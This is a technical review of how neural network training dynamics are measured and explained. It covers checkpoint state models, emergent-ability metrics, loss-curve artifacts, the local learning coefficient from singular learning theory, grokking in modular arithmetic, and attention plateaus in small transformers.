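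The result of 22 out of 26 is hard to judge without a comparison with random groups of tokens. The labels also describe the text rather than the model's computation. To show that the model learns to carry by moving along a particular direction, researchers would have to block that movement and see whether the model still learns to carry. The resources needed for frequent measurements are another obstacle. The arithmetic experiment took measurements at most 20 steps apart, while Pythia's public checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart.

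### Sorting checkpoints into states

One can also ignore the loss and look at how the weights change. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 40 seeds per task and computed 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. It then fitted a hidden Markov model to the results. Such a model treats a sequence of measurements as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, so a training run can be described as a sequence of states.

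On addition modulo 113, a task that produces grokking, runs with different random seeds passed through different states. The runs that generalised soonest went straight from the first state to the final one, and the overall size of their weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs first moved to states where weight size had fallen by only 0.59 or as much as 2.08 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to learn more slowly.

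For an ordinary image classifier, all 40 runs followed the same path. When the team removed batch normalization and residual connections, two standard components that stabilise training, the path forked. Runs on the faster path took about 3,500 steps on average to reach the accuracy threshold, compared with about 7,300 on the slower one. Conversely, adding normalization layers to the modular addition network and training it with smaller batches removed the forks and made learning about 30 times faster. Whether runs can take different paths therefore depends on the training setup as much as on the task.

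The share of time spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in learning time for modular addition, but only 9.4% for the ordinary image classifier. The shares are calculated from the whole training path, so the 97.7% doesn't measure how well they would predict learning time in advance. It is also high partly because a run that learns late will have spent much of its time in the earlier states. The method always returns discrete states, even for the image classifier, whose training was smooth, so finding them isn't evidence that learning happens in stages. They are still useful for comparing seeds.

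### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

A curve can also mislead by showing a jump where the model improved gradually. Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps can come from how researchers score the answers.

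Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, and the score counts only perfect answers. The chance of a perfect answer is then p¹⁰. The last column gives the loss per token, −ln p.

| p | Perfect answers (p¹⁰) | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 0.22 |
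| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.01 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model improves a great deal, but its score on a test of 100 questions rises only from about zero to about three. A similar increase in p, from 0.8 to 0.99, raises the score from 11 to 90. This jump reflects a real gain in usefulness, but it doesn't require a sudden change inside the network.

This argument can't explain a jump in the loss itself, because the loss has no threshold. In the experiments with odd and even bits, the loss on single tasks drops abruptly. Minniti and colleagues repeated the test with 64 such tasks and found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times wider than the fall on a typical task. The sudden changes that Chang and colleagues saw on single tokens are also changes in loss. Abrupt drops can average into a smooth curve, so a smooth average, even of a continuous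 metric, doesn't establish that a model learned gradually.

Measurements inside the network provide another reply, since a change in behaviour sometimes accompanies a change in structure. Michaud and colleagues point out that induction heads form during a short part of training, and that this coincides with a jump in the model's ability to use earlier text. But internal measurements can also support the critics' view. In grokking, researchers have found progress measures that improve steadily well before test accuracy jumps, which suggests that the mechanism forms more gradually than the accuracy curve implies.

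The original dispute was mostly about models of different sizes, where each may have several times as many parameters as the one before. With gaps that wide, even a gradual change can look sudden. It is easier to tell whether a change is sudden within a single run, because the checkpoints can be close together. This requires plotting the loss for the particular task alone and checking whether the drop recurs with other seeds.

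A logarithmic horizontal axis can make a slow improvement late in training look like a sudden drop in the loss. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 100,000, the second half of the run takes up only 6% of the width.

### Bends that require no new skill

A bend in the loss curve can also have causes that have little to do with what the network has learned. The most common is a drop in the learning rate. For example, if the loss is L = ½x² and each gradient includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the parameter x keeps jittering around zero, where the loss is lowest. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss is about 0.026. Cutting the rate to 0.01 lowers it to about 0.0025, even though x is centred on zero at both rates.

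In a real run, this kind of bend begins when the schedule lowers the learning rate. Researchers can restart from a checkpoint just before that point and keep the rate high. If the bend disappears, the schedule caused it. They can also average the parameters over neighbouring steps, which removes much of the jitter at any learning rate. If the averaged network already has the lower loss, lowering the rate only revealed earlier progress. Lowering the rate can do more than reveal earlier progress, however, because benchmark scores sometimes jump at the same time.

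A change in the data mixture can shift the training loss within a single step. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 on web text and 1.0 on code, which is more predictable. If the share of code rises from 10% to 40%, the average loss drops from 2.35 to 1.90 before the model has learned anything from the new mixture. The switch to midtraining in Olmo 3 also changes the data mixture. Plotting the loss on a fixed validation set, with a separate curve for each kind of text, avoids this effect. None of these curves should jump at the switch, though their slopes may change afterwards.

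Starting at step 2,000 of a training run, Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text containing many tokens that an earlier model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The loss on unchanged validation data then fell 11% faster. The training loss also fell faster, but that alone would prove little because the training text had changed.

A spike is a sudden rise in the loss, usually followed by a recovery. An unusual batch can cause one, and so can a learning rate that is too high for the local curvature, as in the full-batch runs at the edge of stability. The recovery is easy to mistake for a breakthrough if the plot begins in the middle of a spike. If the loss only returns to its trend from before the spike, the network has probably just regained what it lost. Logged gradient sizes often spike at about the same time. Rerunning from an earlier checkpoint with different batches or a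 lower learning rate may avoid the spike.

Finally, the training loss at each step comes from a different batch, and some batches are easier than others. If a batch holds 512 documents whose average losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the batch loss has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√512 = 0.022 from chance alone. A dip of 0.05 is a little over two standard deviations, so it would occur by chance thousands of times in a run of 1.4 million steps. Such dips last a single step, do not appear in the validation loss and move elsewhere when the data order changes. Smoothing removes them but also blurs real transitions. After averaging over 1,000 steps, a drop that took 50 steps appears to take about 1,000.

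## Measuring the complexity of the solution during training

Two checkpoints can have the same training loss even though one network has memorised its examples and the other has found a rule. Measuring the complexity of each solution might distinguish them, and a change in complexity might reveal a transition that doesn't appear in the loss curve. The number of parameters can't serve as this measure because it stays the same throughout training.

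### Why counting parameters fails

In the two-weight network, the data determine only the product ab. If the correct multiplier is 6, the weights can be 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or any other pair with that product.

Larger networks have many more ways to change their parameters without changing their output. For example, two neurons in a layer can swap places, or a ReLU neuron can double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values. They lose this freedom when the outgoing weight is nonzero, so the number of parameters that matter depends on the current weights and can change during training.

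Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a first-order effect on those predictions. Otherwise the model is singular. Classical formulas for complexity assume a regular model and add one half for each parameter. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for singular models, replaces this total with a number that depends on the shape of the loss surface.

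### Complexity as shrinking volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's number so that it applies to a single solution. Take a minimum of the loss and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

with an extra logarithmic factor in some cases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits of information it takes to specify the parameters that much more precisely.

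In a quadratic bowl, the loss stays below ε within a distance of the minimum proportional to ε^(1/2). In d dimensions, the volume of this region is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives the classical value λ = d/2. For a loss of w⁴ in one dimension, the distance is ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 |
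| w₁² + … + w_d² | d | d/2 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 2 | 1/2 |
| ½(6 − ab)² | 2 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 1/4 |

The first two rows have the same LLC although one bowl is a hundred times steeper, so the LLC is not the same as sharpness. The LLC also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise the LLC, because the lowest coefficient inside it determines the value.

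A low LLC means that a solution is simple for a particular network, which may not match any ordinary idea of simplicity. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, objected that a preference for low LLC therefore can't by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. Lau and colleagues agree, and give the example of a model with one parameter w that outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ copies the input and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and copying has an LLC of 1/2, so the table is simpler by this measure. They conjecture that LLC matches ordinary simplicity better in real networks.

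### When a more complex solution wins

The LLC matters to a Bayesian learner. After n examples, its distribution over parameter settings weights each setting w by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss, multiplied by whatever weight w had at the start. Near a minimum with loss L, most of the total comes from settings within about 1/n of that loss. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the region's total weight is roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

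F ≈ n·L + λ ln n

The learner tends to settle in the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,176 | A |
| 19,800 | 2,079 | 2,079 | neither |
| 30,000 | 3,103 | 3,009 | B |

B always predicts better, but only by 0.01 per example, so it takes about 19,800 examples for this advantage to outweigh the penalty for complexity. Around the crossover, 500 more examples are enough to shift the odds from ten to one for A to ten to one for B. In singular learning theory, this jump is a phase transition. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one for each region's initial weight, and these can move the crossover.

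### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

In this calculation, n is the number of examples, not training steps, and gradient descent follows a single parameter setting rather than a distribution over parameter settings. Experiments therefore have to test whether the theory also describes training.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two kinds of learning in a small autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and at many of its critical points the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon includes all six and has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC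 of 8.5. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because the data fix three more parameters, two for the new arrow and one for its bias, and each adds 0.5.

The free-energy formula predicted that a Bayesian learner would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When the team sampled from the actual distribution, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Gradient descent stalled at polygons from the same family, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, but the team never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon. The longest sequence of transitions they list ends at a modified pentagon with a loss of 0.0618. Its LLC is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's, so the two terms of the formula would favour the hexagon for any amount of data.

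Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of transition necessarily implies the other. A Bayesian distribution can shift to a distant region as soon as that region has lower free energy, whereas gradient descent has to travel there and may meet a barrier. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for those two.

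Two findings best support applying the Bayesian theory to gradient descent. The same critical points shape both Bayesian learning and gradient descent in this model, and Mingard and colleagues found close agreement between trained and randomly sampled networks. However, Pakman and colleagues found a sizeable gap between the two kinds of network on small datasets. The stepwise rise in complexity is also weak evidence for a Bayesian explanation, because saddle-to-saddle theory predicts it without any Bayesian reasoning.

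### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so researchers disturb the parameters and measure how much the loss rises. The estimate at a checkpoint w* is

λ̂ = nβ · [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

The average is over settings w drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

A larger β makes the sampling favour low-loss settings more strongly, and a larger γ pulls the samples more strongly towards the checkpoint w*. The usual sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, takes gradient steps on random batches, as ordinary training does, but adds a pull towards w* and random noise at each step.

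A single quadratic direction with loss ½hw² shows why this works. Without the pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) whatever the curvature h, so the estimate is 1/2, as it should be. With the pull, it becomes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

A direction contributes 0.45 when nβh is nine times γ, but only 0.05 when nβh is a ninth of γ. A strong pull therefore makes the estimate undercount gently curved directions.

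A weak pull makes the estimate too low at checkpoints that are not minima, which is nearly all of them. If the loss has a steady slope g in some direction, the samples drift downhill, and that direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. This can make the estimate negative, which makes no sense for a measure of complexity. Raising γ shrinks this error but makes the estimate miss more of the gently curved directions. The estimate can also diverge if the steps are too large or fail to converge if they are too small.

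Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In an image classifier, settings known to help generalisation, such as a higher learning rate or smaller batches, gave lower estimates and better test accuracy. The true values are unknown for nonlinear networks like this one, so researchers mostly rely on the order of the estimates rather than their size.

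### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) used the LLC to divide whole training runs into stages. One model was a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression. Each input was a list of number pairs that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next value.

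The team estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or dipped close to it. The stages are therefore periods of rising or falling complexity, separated by brief pauses. They then looked for other changes in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Independent change |
|---|---|---|
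| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions, learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token strengthen |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and predictions improve later in a text |
| Language 5 | from 17,000 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
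| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the earlier pairs |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights fall to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression 5 | from 320,000 | None found |

Eight of the ten stages had a match, and the boundaries were similar across five seeds in each setting, except late in the language runs. The LLC also revealed boundaries that other measures did not. In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian showed only one of the four boundaries, although two were clearly visible in the loss.

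However, some of the matches are loose. Regression stages 3 and 4 involve the same changes, so little independent evidence supports the boundary between them. In the language model, the heads that later formed the induction circuit started to read from one another's outputs during stage 2, before this showed in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. The circuit therefore began to form before the stage in which the induction heads appear. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the use of logarithmic time.

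The estimated LLC fell during language stage 3 and regression stages 3 and 4. This was a surprise because complexity grows in both saddle-to-saddle theory and the usual Bayesian transition. A fall in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is still missing. In the regression model, the weights that fell to zero may partly explain the drop, since they leave many other parameters with no effect on the output.

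### One attention head at a time

A single number for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimate by letting only one head's weights vary while the rest of the network stayed fixed, or by measuring the loss on a different kind of text.

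The curves for all 16 heads of the same two-layer language model started out similar and then separated into groups. A clustering algorithm could find these groups from the shapes of the curves alone. The groups matched the heads' functions: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, and predicting multigrams. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as an opening bracket followed later by a closing one. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many multigrams ended with higher values than heads that performed a simple operation such as induction.

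The two induction heads ended training with almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the worst-affected examples were indeed full of punctuation and special characters.

The team also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams, and used its predictions as the data for the LLC estimates. During stage 3, the estimates for the first layer's multigram heads began to fall while those for the second layer's heads rose. This was odd because ablation indicated that the first-layer heads were involved in multigrams throughout training. The team guessed that these heads were forgetting simple multigrams and starting to pass information to the second layer,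 which could then handle more complex ones.

Several tests supported this. At step 8,500, removing one of the first-layer heads damaged one set of multigrams, but by the end of training it mainly damaged bracket matching, the specialty of a particular second-layer head. The team also disrupted only the signal from the first layer's multigram heads to that second-layer head. Predictions for nested brackets got worse, starting around the time the team expected the change of role. For brackets without nesting, the disruption had little effect by the end of training.

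The multigram circuit is good evidence that intermediate states have their own structure, because the first-layer heads performed one function and later a different one. Ablating the final model could have revealed the later function but not the earlier one. However, the evidence comes mostly from one small model without MLPs. The LLC also only helped researchers decide where to look, and they needed ablation and patching to establish what the heads were doing.

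### Comparing the LLC with a known circuit in a larger model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested these ideas on all 154 public checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They first used ablation, probing and patching to identify 26 heads and MLPs that help the model close brackets. Then they measured the geometry of the loss for all 144 heads and MLPs in the model.

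The standard sampler failed at this scale because it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the checkpoint. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little besides the pull. Ji and colleagues instead limited the disturbances to a region where the predictions hardly changed.

At the final checkpoint, ablating heads and MLPs with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. Across training, changes in a component's average curvature tracked changes in its ablation effect, with a typical correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But pairing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all the components gave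 nearly the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model.

The team also counted the directions in which the data tightly constrain each component's weights, which is closer to what the LLC is supposed to measure. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. The bracket circuit's components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't increase the count. The count also kept growing as the team raised the parameter corresponding to nβ, so it gave no stable value for the LLC.

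Within the region where predictions hold, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the entire estimate. The full set of curvatures may therefore be enough at this scale, without the higher-order effects that distinguish singular learning theory. Oddly, the standard sampler's estimates tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which the local measurements did not, so the usual estimates may be useful even when they don't measure what the theory defines.

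### Predictions made in advance

The main criticism of this research is that it has matched transitions to events that researchers already knew about or found by searching afterwards. Hoogland and colleagues drew their boundaries first and then looked for changes, and with enough measures, something will change during almost any long stretch of training. Induction heads were already known, and the team chose a two-layer attention-only model partly to compare its results with earlier work on induction.

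The criticism is weaker against some of the later results. Researchers made the prediction about the head that specialised in code before they ran the ablation that confirmed it. Newer methods also predict how a change in the training data will affect the network, and researchers can check these predictions by retraining.

These methods use susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to an outside field. To measure one, a researcher samples disturbed versions of a single attention head and records each version's loss on all the data and on one chosen token. The covariance between the two losses indicates, without retraining, how the head's tolerance for disturbance would change if that token became slightly more common in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate known groups of heads in a 3-million-parameter transformer, and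 names the quality of the sampling as the method's main limitation.

The effect of an example can also change during training. Hoogland (2025) predicts in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can peak at a transition or even change sign. An example about robins might help a network with penguins while it is learning what birds have in common, then hurt while it is learning how they differ. Hoogland confirmed the prediction in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories. In language models, changes in influence between tokens again lined up with stages that were already known.

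*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that would produce a particular internal structure. One experiment identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, then trained new models with those tokens given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss. With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With extra weight they formed sooner, and models trained with four times the weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This confirms the prediction, but anyone who knows what induction heads do could have guessed that giving repeated sequences no weight in the loss would prevent them from forming.

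In a second experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the counts. Both rules have zero loss, so according to the free-energy formula, the one with the lower LLC should be favored. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find strings that would raise the LLC of the nesting rule, which were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They added more of these strings to the training data and trained 100 new models.

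All 100 models learned to compare counts. Their average accuracy on the strings left out of training was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for models trained on the original data. As predicted, the LLC had risen for the nesting solutions and hardly changed for the counting ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the added strings have incorrect counts and so give the network more training in counting.

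Wang and Murfet also tried the opposite intervention, adding strings meant to raise the LLC of the counting rule. Average accuracy rose to 0.497, but not in the way they intended, because the LLC fell for both kinds of solution, and fell more for nesting. They suggest that the added data was too large a change for a method that assumes small ones. They describe the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian theory as a hypothesis, which their results support but do not prove.

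None of these experiments predicted when an unfamiliar transition would occur in a run already under way. Once the stages have been seen with one seed, they are fairly predictable with the next, but this requires no theory. The free-energy formula can't predict the timing in its current form because it requires the loss and LLC of the next solution, which nobody knows before some network has reached it. It also expresses the timing as a number of examples, with no rule for converting that into training steps.

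## Small models watched through a whole run

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by training a small network on a task whose solution they can work out completely, then looking for that solution at every earlier checkpoint.

### A million steps of division

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic results. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. They trained the network on half of the table.

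The network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the half of the table held out from training, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to get almost everything right. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. The time needed to generalise increased quickly as the training set shrank. On a table of permutations, when the network saw 25% to 30% of the entries, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time by 40% to 50%. On one complicated polynomial, the network only memorised its training data, even when it saw 95% of the table.

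With weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes to training. But the million-step run did not use weight decay, which is a problem for some later explanations.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a transformer solves one of these tasks. Their main network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They trained it with weight decay for 40,000 steps, using all the training pairs at every step. Test accuracy jumped around step 10,000.

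The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. It turns an input a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. Adding 113 to a turns the angle through k full circles, so the wrapping around happens automatically. The attention layer and the MLP then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

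cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency k would separate the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 differs from the correct one by 112/113 of a full turn, so it scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score 1.4.

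Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

### Progress during the plateau

At any checkpoint, one can write the network's logits as a sum of waves in a and b. Nanda and colleagues used this to define two progress measures.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves that the rotation method uses and discards the rest. It falls as that method becomes able to solve the task alone.
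- **Excluded loss** discards those waves and keeps the rest, and covers only the training examples. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers, which involve many frequencies, and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
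| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network switches from memorisation to a method that generalises, while the training and test losses both stay flat. The training loss doesn't change because both methods get the training examples right. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the test loss stays high because the memorised solution still adds noise to the answers for unfamiliar pairs. Test performance improves only when weight decay removes the memorised solution.

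This is unusually direct evidence that a checkpoint can contain an organised mechanism before it shows in the network's behaviour. The circuit began to form thousands of steps before the ability appeared, which complicates the idea that the two should appear together.

However, Nanda and colleagues could not have used either measure to predict the drop in test loss during the run, because both require the finished network's five frequencies, and another seed may lead to different ones. They also had no threshold for predicting when the drop would come. The sum of the squared weights can be computed without knowing the frequencies, and it also fell during circuit formation, but it doesn't show what is forming.

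### Why the network changes its method

A network that already fits its training data seems to have little reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is the cost of large weights. With weight decay, training in effect minimises

cross-entropy + ½α‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α is the strength of the weight decay. Once every training answer is correct, the network can still lower the first term by making its logits larger, and so its answers more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which raise the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, strengthening it and weakening the memorising one lowers the total.

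The general circuit must also be slower to learn, or the network would use it from the start. In a simulation, the team made each circuit's strength the product of two numbers and gave the general circuit a much smaller starting number. This delays learning for the same reason as in the two-weight network, and the simulation grokked. When both circuits were equally fast, test loss fell immediately, and when the general circuit was the less efficient one, test loss never fell.

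Each additional example gives the memorising circuit more to store but requires nothing more of the general circuit, so the theory predicts that memorising is more efficient below some critical number of examples. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113.

1. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits as the dataset grew. Networks that used the rotation method did not.
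2. A network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. The team trained networks on the full table and then on small subsets of it. Below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to near zero, which they call ungrokking.
3. The critical size should not depend on how strong the weight decay is. The ungrokking curves for different strengths almost coincided.
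4. Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that reached 83%.

Ungrokking is the most impressive of these results, because the networks lost an ability without training on any new or contradictory examples, and the theory had predicted roughly where this would happen. The fourth result is weaker evidence, because the theory was equally compatible with a mixture and with one circuit dominating completely.

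The main gap in Varma and colleagues' explanation is grokking without weight decay, as in the million-step run. They suggest that gradient descent tends somewhat toward efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency. That would explain why stronger weight decay speeds up grokking, but they did not test the idea. They also do not explain why general circuits develop more slowly or why the delay before grokking grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

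### How general the explanation is

Grokking also occurs outside modular arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to Varma and colleagues, Liu and colleagues produced it on non-arithmetic tasks by starting with very large weights, so that the network memorised quickly and regularisation took a long time to shrink the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggest it can occur in any model whose search for a solution depends on both error and complexity. This fits the general idea of circuit efficiency, but it also means that a delayed jump in test accuracy does not by itself show that a particular circuit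 has formed.

Later researchers have extended the rotation result and examined whether the delay is necessary. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on modular addition with pictures in place of symbols. The generator also grokked, and Fourier analysis showed that it combined periodic features through the same trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) changes the transformer's architecture to remove the freedom it would use to memorise. One version limits the geometry of the internal vectors, and another forces the network to treat a + b and b + a alike. The hypothesis is that such a network would skip the long memorising phase entirely. Hu and colleagues had already got faster runs with normalization layers and smaller batches, which shows that the delay depends partly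 on the training setup.

### Plateaus with fresh data

All these networks saw the same examples thousands of times. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) drew 256 new examples at every step and used no weight decay, which ruled out the possibility that hidden progress occurs only when a network must first unlearn what it memorised. In their main task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input begins 3, 5, 14, the output should begin 3, 8, 2.

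The loss still stalled, roughly from step 50 to 150, then dropped sharply. During the stall, the network got the first output right but tended to repeat one token for the rest. About 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and the internal vectors at different output positions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

In the correct solution, each output position attends only to the one or two inputs it needs. Gopalani and Hu therefore measured progress as the share of total attention, in absolute value, that falls on those inputs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the rise came before the loss dropped.

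They then tested whether attention was slowing the network's learning. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the first step shortened the plateau and reduced the repetition. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau much longer. When they gave a new network the final attention weights and embeddings and trained only the rest, the plateau disappeared. Giving it the final MLP instead made little difference.

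These interventions are much stronger evidence than the rise in the progress measure alone, but they don't explain why attention is slow to learn or show that the network was near a saddle point. An earlier study, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), found a similar plateau in a model that filled in missing entries of a matrix. At first the model just copied its input. By the time it could predict the missing numbers, its attention heads had interpretable patterns.

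### Learning facts about invented people

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used a task closer to language modelling. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and generated biographies from sentence templates. For each person, they kept 5 of the 25 templates for each attribute out of training, so a model couldn't do well on the test by memorising sentences. The main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters.

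The model first learned which values each attribute could take. Its loss then stalled at the lowest level it could reach without learning facts about individual people. For a birthplace drawn evenly from 800 cities, that level is ln 800, or about 6.7. After this plateau, the model gradually learned those facts.

To test what changed during the plateau, the team saved checkpoints from one run and trained a new model, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those from one of the checkpoints. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones, but those from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the person's name.

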